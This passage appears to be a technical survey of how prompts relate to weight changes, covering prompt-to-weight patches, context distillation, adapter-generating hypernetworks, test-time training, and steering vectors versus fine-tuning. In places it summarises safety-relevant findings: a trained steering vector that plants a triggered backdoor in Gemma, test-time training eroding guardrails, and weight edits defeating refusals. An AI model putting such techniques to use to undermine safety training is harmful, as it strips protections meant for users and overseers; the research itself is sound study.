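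The matrix $Z$ has an inverse only if the sampled vectors span the whole space. A handful of short examples may well contain fewer tokens than the stream has dimensions. Infinitely many matrices then fit the sample equally well, and we can't tell from the sample which would work on other tokens. To address this, Mazzawi and colleagues add a penalty $\rho\|M\|^2$, which replaces $Z$ with $Z + \rho I$ and favours small matrices, although they set $\rho$ to zero in most of their experiments.

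Dherin and colleagues had already seen the effect of sample size in a one-layer model trained on regression problems. They computed each fixed patch from 1 to 100 sample queries and tested it on 100 new ones. Patches computed from very few queries fitted those queries but did worse on the new ones, and the gap narrowed as the sample grew.

### Building the patch layer by layer

In a model with many blocks, Mazzawi and colleagues build the patch from the bottom up, as Goldwaser and colleagues did with token patches:

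1. Run the original model on the instruction followed by an example, and record the attention output at every layer.
2. At the first layer, run the model on the example without the instruction and subtract its attention outputs from the recorded ones.
3. Average the differences to get the vector part, and solve the least-squares problem to get the matrix part.
4. Multiply both by a learning rate, add them to the layer's weights, and move up one layer.
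5. Repeat for each layer, always running the model with the patches added so far, and then continue with the next batch of examples.

Both runs include the model's answer to the example, so their tokens line up one to one.

For Gemma, Mazzawi and colleagues solve a separate least-squares problem for each of the MLP's two input matrices. The MLP has no output bias to hold the vector part, so they fit a change to its last matrix that produces roughly the same shift. They rescale the target for this fit to the length of the MLP's output when the instruction is present, so that the patch doesn't destabilise the model.

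### How well fixed patches work

Mazzawi and colleagues tested the method on the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They compared the original model with the instruction in its prompt against the patched model without it:

| Task | Original model with context | Patched model without context |
|---|---|---|
| Add three numbers | 100 | 100 |
| French word to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Spanish word to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
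| Country to capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Look up a value in a new 32-entry dictionary | 100 | 91 |
| Toxicity left after rewriting (lower is better) | 6.7 | 6.2 |

The patches for the first four tasks and the rewriting task came from ten examples or fewer, which is impressive, but some of the scores are easier to reach than they look. The arithmetic problems used three single-digit numbers, and the 100% is the best result over ten steps on a test set of 20 problems. The translation scores measure how similar the answer is to the correct word, according to another language model, not the share of words translated correctly. In the rewriting task, the model had to turn toxic comments (initially 90.5% toxic) into harmless ones with the same meaning. The patched model removed slightly more toxicity than the prompted one, but its rewrites were less similar to the reference answers, at 62.2 against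 68.1.

It may seem odd that the patch did so much worse on capitals, which the model already knew, than on a dictionary it had never seen. The tests differ in what they ask of the patch. Mazzawi and colleagues tested capitals on 100 pairs that they had not used to compute the patch, whereas the dictionary questions had the same wording as those in the sample. When they reworded the dictionary questions, for example by asking what the dictionary stored under a key, accuracy fell sharply:

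| Dictionary entries | Patched model, same wording (%) | Patched model, new wording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 83.3 |
| 8 | 99 | 79.1 |
| 16 | 98 | 53.0 |
| 32 | 91 | 42.7 |

Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. A new wording produces different activations, and the least-squares problem doesn't constrain how the patch behaves on them. For the same reason, a fixed patch computed from a jailbreak prompt would probably work best on requests similar to those used to compute it. An attacker who can edit the weights has little reason to accept that limit, because they can also use ordinary fine-tuning.

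### Exact conversion with linear attention

A fixed change can reproduce a prompt exactly if the model uses linear attention, the version without softmax. A head's output is then $\big(\sum_i v_ik_i^\top\big)q$, where only $q$ comes from the current token, and we can split the sum into the prompt's tokens and the tokens that came later:

$$\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{prompt}} v_ik_i^\top\Big)q + \Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{later}} v_ik_i^\top\Big)q.$$

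The first matrix, which comes from the prompt, is the same for every later token. In *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) store it in each attention layer as an extra bias term and delete the prompt. In general, changing the layer's existing weights can't replace this bias term. If all the later input vectors were zero, the second sum would be zero for any key and value weights, but the prompt's matrix would remain.

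Chen and colleagues tested the conversion on a 12-layer linear-attention model. In each test sequence, certain letters were followed by the same letter every time they appeared, so the model could predict the following letter only from context. The model scored 99.95% with the prompt, 2.23% without it, and 99.95% again after the conversion.

With softmax, each token's share of attention depends on its match with $q$ and on all the other tokens' matches, so the prompt's contribution no longer separates out as a fixed matrix. Chen and colleagues tried an approximate conversion on GPT-2. Without the prompt, the model's output scores differed from the prompted ones by 16.56%, and the conversion reduced this to 9.17%. The converted model kept some of the prompt's content. In one example, where the prompt mentioned Bill Gates, it continued "He is the CEO of" with "Microsoft", while the unconverted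 model without the prompt wrote about a cryptocurrency exchange.

These results are consistent with the rank-one theorem, because Chen and colleagues want one change that works for every later token, while the theorem allows a new change for each token. Their bias term also differs from an ordinary weight edit because standard models have no place for it. They note that adding it is equivalent to giving a recurrent network a different starting state, which makes it more like a saved conversation than a change to what the model learned in training.

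### Distilling a prompt into the weights

For ordinary models, the standard way to make a prompt permanent is context distillation. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the prompt $c$, and another copy, the student, doesn't. The student trains until its answers resemble the teacher's. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta_c}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

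where $\theta$ and $\theta_c$ are the weights before and after training, $x$ is a question, $y$ is the teacher's answer, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Unlike the least-squares patch, this compares only the models' outputs, so the student's internal vectors are free to differ from the teacher's.

The result also depends on which questions are used in training. Charakorn and colleagues distilled 100 passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, into a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. When they trained on the test question itself, the student reached 98.8% of the score that the model gets with the passage in its prompt. When they trained on 20 other questions about the passage, it reached only 50.6%. Using 100 questions raised this to 65.0% but took more than ten minutes per passage. So it's fairly easy to find weights that reproduce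 a prompt's effect on one known question, but much harder when the questions aren't known in advance.

The student can also outperform the teacher, so a distilled model is not simply a copy of the prompted one. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) let the student write its own answers without the prompt, then train it towards the probabilities that the prompted teacher assigns to each token of those answers. This way, the student learns to correct its own mistakes, whereas ordinary distillation trains it only on the teacher's answers. One of their prompts contained instructions for classifying text for safety. Llama-3.2-3B scored 30.7% without that prompt, 69.5% with it, and 83.1% after on-policy distillation. Ordinary distillation did about as well on this task (83.3%) but worse in most of their other tests.

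Distillation can also change behaviour unrelated to the prompt. When Ye and colleagues distilled advice about a simple navigation game into a small Qwen model, the model's score on an unrelated instruction-following test fell from 67.3% to 65.1% with ordinary distillation, and to 67.1% with their method. Restoring the original model after distillation requires a saved copy of the old weights, whereas a prompt can just be deleted.

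*When Context Returns* (2026) checks whether distillation has worked by putting the prompt back. If the model has fully absorbed the prompt, this should make no difference, but across 14 combinations of models and tasks, it often did. In some cases the prompt still helped, so the weights had absorbed only part of it. In others, restoring the prompt made the model get questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it.

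Charakorn and colleagues name safety prompts as prime candidates for distillation because developers otherwise have to keep them in the context all the time. A developer who distills a safety prompt would have to test the new model both with and without the original prompt, since good results in one condition don't guarantee good results in the other.

### Networks that write adapters from text

Distillation needs a new training run for every prompt. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, can do most of that training in advance. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) trained one that takes a plain-English description of a task and produces a LoRA adapter for it in a single pass. Training the hypernetwork directly on whether the adapted model answered correctly generalised better to new tasks than training it to imitate existing adapters.

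According to *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, the language model Mistral-7B averaged 67.7% on ten benchmarks with these adapters, compared with 60.6% when the task description was in its prompt and 55.8% with a plain prompt. Most of the advantage over prompting seems to come from extra training rather than from turning the description into a weight change. The hypernetwork had also trained on worked examples from 479 tasks, and a single adapter trained on all of those tasks, with no description, scored 66.3%. The description still has some influence, since adapters made from mismatched descriptions scored lower.

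Charakorn and colleagues' later system, Doc-to-LoRA, converts whole documents. Its hypernetwork takes the activations that a document produces in the target model and outputs a rank-8 adapter for the MLP in each block. They trained it on the distillation objective over a large collection of documents, so it learned to predict roughly what distillation would have produced. On SQuAD, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score it gets with the passage in its prompt. Conversion took less than a second, while ordinary distillation took more than 100 seconds.

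For long documents, the system makes one adapter per chunk and stacks them, so five chunks give an adapter of rank 40. This fits the counting argument, because a longer text usually has more separate effects to reproduce and a low-rank matrix can hold only a limited number. In one test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in a long document. The adapted model reproduced it almost perfectly from documents of up to 40,000 tokens, five times the underlying model's context window. But the researchers suspect that the hypernetwork has learned a biased form of distillation, which works best when the later questions are about the document.

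Liu, Wang and colleagues (*SHINE*, 2026) point out that earlier generators of this kind compute each layer's update using information from that layer and the ones below it. Their hypernetwork also passes information from deep layers back to shallow ones, as gradient descent does. *LatentSkill* (2026) and *Parametric Skills* (2026) both apply the idea to AI agents, turning a written description of a skill into an adapter so that the agent no longer needs the text in its context.

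*Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that these generated adapters concentrate their effect in fewer directions than fine-tuned ones do. Generated adapters for different documents also resemble each other, while fine-tuned ones are nearly at right angles to each other. The same text can therefore produce very different weight changes depending on the method, which makes it harder to screen uploaded adapters by their geometry.

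### Test-time training

In test-time training, the model updates its weights by gradient descent on the text it has just received. Liu and colleagues say this is closely related to their own method, which predicts the update instead.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, introduce the idea with a transformer that has no attention at all. Such a model can predict the next token only from the current one, because it has no memory of anything earlier. Now let it take a gradient step after each token:

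$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1}),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the model's error in predicting token $x_t$ from $x_{t-1}$, and $\eta$ is the step size. After a few hundred tokens, $W_t$ contains information about all of them, and the model can use it for the next prediction.

This barely helped when Tandon and colleagues applied it to a model trained in the usual way. They then trained the starting weights $W_0$ to give a low error *after* the updates, which means calculating gradients through the updates. With these starting weights, the model without attention predicted almost as well as one with full attention.

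The full system keeps attention but limits it to roughly the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step on the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed during use, which is meant to protect what the model learned in pretraining. For models with three billion parameters, prediction improved with longer contexts at the same rate as under full attention, and at 128,000 tokens the system ran 2.7 times as fast as full attention. The system also trains on the model's own output, taking a gradient step once the model has produced enough tokens to fill a batch.

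Here the prompt changes the stored weights, whereas an implicit weight change is only another way to describe the prompt's effect. Text that has left the attention window can therefore still affect later answers. A provider that hosts such a model can keep the weight file private and still let every customer alter the working weights by sending text. Customers can make only the changes that gradient descent produces from their text in the layers the provider leaves open. But because prompts change the weights, a definition of tamper resistance that covers weight changes and excludes prompts is ambiguous for this system.

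Test-time training usually changes a model's weights only temporarily, because systems normally discard the updated weights after each answer. Even so, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that these updates erode safety training.

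## How steering vectors and weight changes match, and where they part

The vector that Dherin and colleagues added to the MLP's output bias acted as a steering vector for a single token, whereas an ordinary steering vector is the same at every token. Whether adding an ordinary steering vector amounts to changing the weights matters for safety claims, because some definitions of tamper resistance cover changes to weights but not to activations.

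### Steering as a change of bias

A linear layer turns an input $h$ into $Wh + b$. Adding a fixed vector $v$ to the output, with strength $\alpha$, gives

$$(Wh + b) + \alpha v = Wh + (b + \alpha v).$$

The right-hand side is the same layer with a different bias. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to treat steering as a kind of weight change. Unlike a token patch, the new bias is correct for every token, and at any strength. The identity also covers vectors added to the residual stream after a block. In most designs, the MLP's last matrix writes directly into the stream, so adding $v$ to that matrix's bias shifts the stream by $v$.

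The identity holds only if the vector is the same at every token, since a bias can't apply only to, say, the last word of a question. The layer must also have a bias. The MLPs in Gemma and Llama don't, so saving a steering vector in those models would require adding a bias.

Some steering methods compute a different vector for each activation, and Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, work out which of these also fit into the weights. A linear layer can absorb the steering exactly if the steering is affine, meaning that it replaces an activation $x$ with $Mx + c$ for a fixed matrix $M$ and vector $c$. If the steering comes after the layer, the new weights are

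$$W_{\text{new}} = MW, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = Mb + c,$$

and if it comes before the layer, they are $WM$ and $b + Wc$. Zhu and Khalili apply this to a classifier that scores how strongly an activation expresses a concept, using a quadratic formula $x^\top Qx + w^\top x + k$ with $Q$ symmetric. To raise the score fastest, one adds $\alpha(2Qx + w)$ to the activation, which is affine with $M = I + 2\alpha Q$ and $c = \alpha w$. They prove that no smooth score more complicated than a quadratic has this property. Steering based on a more complicated score has to run as a separate calculation at every token.

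After this conversion, the steered model is an ordinary weight file that runs without special code. How easily a change can be undone depends on where the operator keeps it, although *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) counts reversibility among the main practical differences between steering and fine-tuning. A steering vector merged into a bias is as permanent as any other weight edit. If fine-tuning produces a LoRA adapter and the operator keeps it in a separate file, it is as easy to remove as an unmerged steering vector.

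Adding a constant steering vector is equivalent to changing a bias, so a model shown to withstand every weight and bias change up to a certain size also withstands every constant steering vector up to that size. The reverse doesn't follow, because weight changes can do much more than shift a bias.

### What each kind of change can depend on

Xu and colleagues put all three kinds of change into one formula:

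$$h_{\text{out}} = (W + \alpha_1 \Delta W)\,h + (b + \alpha_2 \Delta b).$$

Compared with the original layer, the output moves by $\alpha_1 \Delta W h + \alpha_2 \Delta b$. The first term depends on the input and the second doesn't. For a square layer that is 2,880 numbers wide, the options compare as follows:

| Change | Amount added to the output | Input directions it can respond to | Numbers to store |
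|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to the whole layer | $\alpha(\Delta W h + \Delta b)$ | all 2,880 | about 8.3 million |
| LoRA adapter of rank 8 | $\alpha BAh$ | 8 | 46,080 |
| Steering vector | $\alpha \Delta b$ | none | 2,880 |

A LoRA adapter adds nothing to a layer's output for inputs $h$ where $Ah = 0$, while steering adds the same vector to every activation.

The effect on the model's answer can still vary with the input, because later layers are nonlinear and combine the vector with everything else in the residual stream. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a vector to give Gemma 3 12B a backdoor, so that it would choose risky options if a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. They added the vector at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present. The model followed the rule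 almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector changes the attention queries at the last token, so that the attention heads pick up the trigger when it is present. When the researchers restored the original queries in the later layers, the backdoor stopped working.

A vector that acts at the end of the model has no later layers to combine with. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) covers this case, using a fixed vector to change the scores that the model converts into token probabilities. On mathematics problems, the vector could influence formatting and when the model stopped writing, but it could not adapt reasoning to the context, and LoRA did better.

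Fine-tuning doesn't always use the extra freedom it has. Wang and colleagues also trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on a single layer of the same model and recorded the vector each adapter added at each of 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The 40 vectors nearly always lay along the same line, so the adapter was behaving much like a steering vector. A fixed vector extracted from an adapter worked about as well as the adapter in early layers, but its results varied more and it generalised less well.

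### Preference and utility

To compare the three kinds of change at different strengths, Xu and colleagues separate a model's preference for a trait from its utility, meaning its ability to produce a sensible answer at all. For each query $q$ they take two matched answers, $A_+$ with the trait and $A_-$ with its opposite, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities that the model assigns to these answers, then

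$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}.$$

For example, if steering changes the probabilities from 0.03 and 0.01 to 0.009 and 0.001, preference rises from 1.10 to 2.20 while utility falls from −3.18 to −4.60. The positive review becomes more likely relative to the other one, but both become less likely. Utility is an imperfect measure, because it also falls if the model switches to a third answer that is just as good.

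Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility in one layer each of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on tests of psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten other concepts. Weight edits, LoRA adapters and steering vectors produced similarly shaped curves. Preference rose roughly linearly at small strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest at or near zero strength and declined as the change grew in either direction.

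They explain the decline by supposing that a model's activations normally stay within a small region of the space, which they call a manifold. A small push changes the trait but keeps the activation near that region. A large push moves it to places the later layers never encountered in training, where they can't interpret it reliably. To test this, they model the reliability as a factor $D(\alpha)$ that shrinks with distance from the region, and they fit

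$$\text{preference} = (k\alpha + \beta)\,D(\alpha) + c, \qquad \text{utility} = \beta' D(\alpha) + c'.$$

The fits are close, with $R^2$ above 0.95 in most settings. This is weaker support for the manifold explanation than it seems, because $D$ has three adjustable numbers on each side of zero and can match many smooth shapes. The loss of utility doesn't depend on the explanation, and it limits what attackers can do by turning up the strength, since they need the model to stay useful.

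The method used to find a steering vector affected the results more than the choice of a vector over a weight change. On the psychopathy test, where the unmodified Gemma model scored 50%, a vector computed as the difference between average activations reached only 53%. Trained vectors reached 97 to 99%, almost the same as LoRA adapters and weight edits, which reached 99 to 100%.

### The first-order match in a gated MLP

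The bias identity applies to one linear layer, but a vector that enters before an MLP passes through several matrices and a nonlinear function. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare steering with fine-tuning in this setting. They use the gated MLP found in Llama, Gemma and Qwen:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\,y, \qquad y = \text{act}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}h).$$

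The comparison is "first-order", which means that it keeps every term proportional to a small change and drops any term that multiplies two small changes together. Since $y$ is a product, a small change affects it through the gate factor and through the other factor. To keep the formulas short, write

$$p = \text{act}'(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}h), \qquad g = \text{act}(W_{\text{gate}}h).$$

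Steering before the MLP replaces $h$ with $h + \Delta h$, and the output changes by approximately

$$W_{\text{down}}\big[\,p \odot (W_{\text{gate}}\Delta h) + g \odot (W_{\text{up}}\Delta h)\,\big].$$

Fine-tuning leaves $h$ alone and changes the three matrices, which gives

$$W_{\text{down}}\big[\,p \odot (\Delta W_{\text{gate}}h) + g \odot (\Delta W_{\text{up}}h)\,\big] + \Delta W_{\text{down}}\,y.$$

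The bracketed parts have the same form, but the last term, which comes from the change in the output matrix, has no counterpart in the steering formula. For example, if $W_{\text{down}}$ is zero, the MLP outputs zero whatever vector enters it, so steering before the MLP does nothing, but a change to $W_{\text{down}}$ can still produce an output.

Adila and colleagues describe this term as the only difference, which overstates what steering can match. To match both bracketed terms separately, a single $\Delta h$ would have to satisfy both $W_{\text{gate}}\Delta h = \Delta W_{\text{gate}}h$ and $W_{\text{up}}\Delta h = \Delta W_{\text{up}}h$. These matrices have more rows than columns, so even one of the equations usually has no solution. For any one token, some $\Delta h$ may still give the right total, including the missing term, because only the sum has to match. But that $\Delta h$ depends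 on $h$, so the next token needs a different one. Token patches, which convert activation changes into weight changes, have the same limitation.

Steering after the MLP supplies the missing term directly by adding a vector to the MLP's output. Adila and colleagues recommend steering after the whole block instead, once the MLP's output has been added to the residual stream. In a Llama model, the MLP's output had only 40 to 70% of the magnitude of the block's full output, and the rest came from attention and the residual stream.

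Adding a fixed vector just after the MLP is equivalent to adding it after the block, because the MLP's output is simply summed with the stream. The two positions differ when the added vector depends on the activation, since steering after the block can use the whole stream, while steering after the MLP can use only the MLP's output. Adila and colleagues show that linear steering after the block can approximate linear steering after the MLP. The approximation is good if tokens with similar MLP outputs also have similar activations in the stream.

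### How close steering comes to fine-tuning

For their main experiments, Adila and colleagues trained a small linear adapter after every block, which replaces $h$ with $h + PQh$, where $P$ and $Q$ are thin matrices of rank 8. They call this steering, though a steering vector is usually fixed and $PQh$ changes with the input. On six benchmarks of reading, reasoning and mathematics, the adapters came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, with about 0.04% as many trained parameters.

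With fixed vectors, one per block, the average shortfall was larger, ranging from 1.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 4.7 for Gemma 3 1B. The gap was widest on a test of long nested expressions, where Qwen 3 4B scored 77.1% after full fine-tuning, 74.0% with the rank-8 adapters and 65.3% with fixed vectors. The fixed vectors, though, amounted to at most 0.003% of the models' parameters.

In an earlier study, *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one fixed vector per layer on mathematics problems. The vectors matched or beat full fine-tuning in six of 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, and fell short by up to 6.9 points in the other ten. LoRA adapters came closer to full fine-tuning than the vectors did in nine of those ten. Sinii and colleagues take the results as evidence that the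 models could already reason and that training mostly amplified this ability.

Adila and colleagues then trained LoRA adapters and activation adapters together. Left alone, the two kinds learned nearly the same thing, because early in training both try to reduce the same error and their strongest output directions largely coincide. The researchers therefore forced the activation adapter to write only in directions at right angles to those of the LoRA adapter:

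$$P \;\to\; (I - VV^\top)P,$$

where the columns of $V$ are an orthonormal basis for the LoRA adapter's output directions.

They report that this joint training gains up to 3.8% over either method alone. That figure appears to come from BoolQ, a reading test, where the one-billion-parameter Llama scored 88.5% with joint training and 84.7% with a rank-8 LoRA adapter. The activation adapter alone scored 86.2%, so joint training gained 2.3 points over the better of the two, the largest such gain in the nine comparisons. A rank-16 LoRA adapter, with slightly more parameters than the joint method, scored 88.4%. Across the nine comparisons, joint training beat the rank-16 adapter five times, tied once and lost three times. Joint training sometimes helps, but a larger LoRA adapter provides much of the same gain.

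### Where large changes break the match

A first-order formula becomes less accurate as changes grow. In a gated MLP, $y$ is the product of two factors that both depend on the input. If a change raises both factors from 1 to 1.01, their product rises by 0.0201, and the first-order estimate of 0.02 is almost exact. If it raises both from 1 to 2, the product rises by 3, but the estimate is only 2. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their equivalence may fail for large changes.

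Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, provide a test of this by converting trained LoRA adapters into steering vectors. They imagine turning an adapter up gradually from strength zero and measure the direction in which a layer's activations start to move. This direction is different for each input, so they average it over many prompts to get one vector. (Mazzawi and colleagues used an average in the same way to get the fixed vector for a prompt.) If $s$ lists the strengths of the adapters, the error from treating the movement as a straight line is at most

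$$\tfrac12 \sum_i \sup \|H_i\|\;\|s\|^2,$$

where $H_i$ contains the second derivatives of the $i$-th activation and the supremum runs over all strengths between zero and $s$. The bound grows with the square of the strength. Averaging over prompts adds a second error, which is larger when the direction varies more from one input to another.

They trained adapters for three styles of writing: heavy-handed analogies, bullet points and archaic language. Then they compared the adapters with steering vectors computed from them, using both at all layers. The table shows how often a classifier detected the requested style, including when the researchers asked for several styles at once:

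| Model | Method | Analogies (%) | Bullet points (%) | Archaic language (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Adapters | 82.8 | 98.5 | 87.0 | 89.4 |
| | Steering vectors | 69.8 | 89.2 | 70.2 | 76.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Adapters | 77.5 | 91.2 | 61.3 | 76.7 |
| | Steering vectors | 0.3 | 64.1 | 33.4 | 32.6 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Adapters | 62.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 | 68.5 |
| | Steering vectors | 0.3 | 55.9 | 45.0 | 33.7 |

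On Qwen the vectors kept most of the adapters' effect, but on the other two models they lost more than half of it, and the analogies disappeared almost entirely. A fixed vector plausibly handles analogies worse than a preference for bullet points because an analogy has to fit the question. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss comes from large changes and how much from averaging over prompts. The loss isn't a sign of poor vectors, because when the researchers steered a single layer, vectors made this way averaged 42.6% across the three models, compared with 30.3% for the best existing steering method they tested.

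### Functions that only one method can express

Some differences would remain even if first-order errors vanished. Adila and colleagues show this for a simplified block that computes $x + W_2F(x)$, where $x$ is the residual stream, $W_2$ is the MLP's last matrix, and $F(x)$ is the input to that matrix. Fine-tuning $W_2$ changes only the second term, leaving $x$ unaltered. Linear steering after the block multiplies the whole sum by a matrix, so it always changes both terms together.

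Their example uses two dimensions, with $x$ and $F(x) = \text{ReLU}(x)$ both on the first axis. (ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.) The original block outputs $(x + \text{ReLU}(x),\,0)$, and the two methods can turn this into

$$\text{fine-tuning: } \big(x + \alpha_1\text{ReLU}(x),\;\alpha_2\text{ReLU}(x)\big), \qquad \text{steering: } \big(\beta_1(x + \text{ReLU}(x)),\;\beta_2(x + \text{ReLU}(x))\big).$$

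Suppose we want the first coordinate to be $2x + \text{ReLU}(x)$:

| Function | Value at $x = 1$ | Value at $x = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original, $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ | 2 | −1 |
| Target, $2x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ | 3 | −2 |
| Fine-tuning, $x + \alpha_1\text{ReLU}(x)$ | $1 + \alpha_1$ | −1 |
| Linear steering, $\beta_1(x + \text{ReLU}(x))$ | $2\beta_1$ | $-\beta_1$ |
| Fixed steering vector, $x + \text{ReLU}(x) + c$ | $2 + c$ | $-1 + c$ |
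| Both, $2\big(x + \tfrac12\text{ReLU}(x)\big)$ | 3 | −2 |

Fine-tuning can't change the value at $x = -1$. Linear steering with $\beta_1 = 2$ corrects that value but gives the wrong value, 4, at $x = 1$. A fixed vector also fails, because it would have to raise one value and lower the other. Fine-tuning and linear steering together reach the target exactly by halving the weight on ReLU and doubling the result.

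In general, the combination can produce $Ax + BF(x)$ for any matrix $B$ and any invertible matrix $A$. Steering multiplies the block's output by $A$, and fine-tuning changes $W_2$ to $A^{-1}B$. (The published proof inverts $A - I$ instead, which appears to be a slip and doesn't affect the conclusion.)

The limit on fine-tuning holds only if $F$ stays fixed. Real fine-tuning also changes the matrices inside the MLP. With two ReLU units instead of one, fine-tuning could reach the target on its own, because $x = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$, so a wide MLP may come close to many functions that the example rules out. A fixed steering vector has no internal weights to adjust, so its limit still applies at that layer, and any more selective effect has to come from later layers.

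## What a prompt cannot do that a weight change can

The rank-one theorem shows that every prompt has a matching weight change. It doesn't show the converse, which an attacker who can only prompt the model would need. If someone finds a small weight edit that makes an open-weight model answer questions about nerve agents, the theorem doesn't provide a way to find a prompt with the same effect, or guarantee that one exists.

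The formula for the update shows that a prompt can't reproduce every weight edit. If a prompt changes the attention output by $d$, it changes the result of the MLP's first multiplication by $Wd$, which is always a vector that $W$ can produce. If $W = \text{diag}(1, 0)$, for example, the second number in the result stays at zero whatever the prompt is, but someone who edits the bottom row of $W$ can give it any value. In real models these matrices usually have more rows than columns, so there are output directions that an edit can reach at that layer and a prompt can't.

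The theorem also holds for any weights, even random ones, which limits what we can conclude from it about safety. If we replace the last step of a language model, which turns the final vector into token scores, with a fixed list of scores that puts nearly all the probability on "No", the model answers "No" in every context. Each prompt still changes the attention outputs inside the blocks, so it still has a rank-one update, and the patched model also answers "No". The theorem therefore holds for a model that no prompt can jailbreak as well as for one that every prompt can jailbreak. This example model is useless, but the theorem would also hold for a useful model that refused harmful requests in every context, if anyone could build one. To show that a model's safety training is vulnerable to prompts, someone has to find prompts that defeat it or prove something about its particular weights.

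The "No" model also shows how much more someone can do with access to the weights than with prompts alone. It resists every prompt, but anyone with the weight file can undo that by restoring the original last step.

### Two examples that no soft prompt can fit

Most research on the limits of prompting is about two more powerful methods, soft prompts and prefix-tuning. A soft prompt puts trained vectors where word vectors would normally go, and these vectors need not match any word. Prefix-tuning also inserts trained vectors at the start of the context in every later layer. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, point out that every text prompt corresponds to some soft prompt and every soft prompt to some prefix, but not the other way round. Text prompts therefore can't do anything that prefixes can't, but they may not be able to do everything that soft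 prompts can.

Soft prompts can select many more behaviors than text prompts can. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the instruction is one token long, and the model answers a one-token question with one token. There are 27 ways to assign answers to questions, and the three possible instructions can select at most three of them. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which a single soft token can select any assignment. They also tested an ordinary model, LLaMA-7B, using each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt, and got 24,426 different continuations. By varying one soft token instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences without searching exhaustively.

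Even so, soft prompts of any length fail on some very small tasks. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a single transformer layer with two training examples. The inputs, $[x_1, x_0]$ and $[x_2, x_0]$, end in the same token. The layer has to produce a different output at $x_0$ for each.

Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the attention outputs at $x_0$ in the two examples without a prompt, and let $p$ be the output that $x_0$ would get from the prompt alone. The vector $p$ is the same in both examples because it depends only on $x_0$ and the prompt. When the prompt is present, attention divides its shares between the prompt and the example, and the output is a mixture of $p$ and $u_i$. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the attention outputs that would make the MLP give the right answers, the prompt has to satisfy

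$$\lambda_1 u_1 + (1-\lambda_1)\,p = t_1, \qquad \lambda_2 u_2 + (1-\lambda_2)\,p = t_2,$$

with both $\lambda$s strictly between 0 and 1. Now choose the examples so that $u_1$ is at right angles to $u_2$, $t_1$ and $t_2$. Taking the dot product of each equation with $u_1$ gives

$$\lambda_1|u_1|^2 + (1-\lambda_1)\,p\cdot u_1 = 0, \qquad (1-\lambda_2)\,p\cdot u_1 = 0.$$

The first equation makes $p \cdot u_1$ negative and the second makes it zero, so no prompt works. (If the MLP sends several inputs to the same output, $u_1$ has to be at right angles to all the corresponding targets, which takes a few more dimensions.)

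Changing the MLP's weights solves the problem. The MLP receives different inputs in the two examples, $x_0 + u_1$ and $x_0 + u_2$, so training can map each to its own target. Wang and colleagues confirmed this on a small layer with 10 numbers per token. Adding soft tokens stopped reducing the error once the prompt reached a certain length, while training either the whole MLP or a LoRA adapter of width two brought the error almost to zero.

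Wang and colleagues' other results are weaker. They prove that some datasets of $n$ examples need at least $n$ soft tokens, and that a LoRA adapter can fit $n$ examples with a number of parameters proportional to $n$ times the vector length. But $n$ soft tokens also contain $n$ times the vector length in parameters, so the two bounds don't show that LoRA needs fewer parameters. For deeper models, they prove a limit only when each layer's effect is small enough to make the whole network invertible, so that two different inputs can't give the same output, whatever prompt precedes them. They leave open whether their two-example construction extends to several layers.

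### What a prefix does to attention

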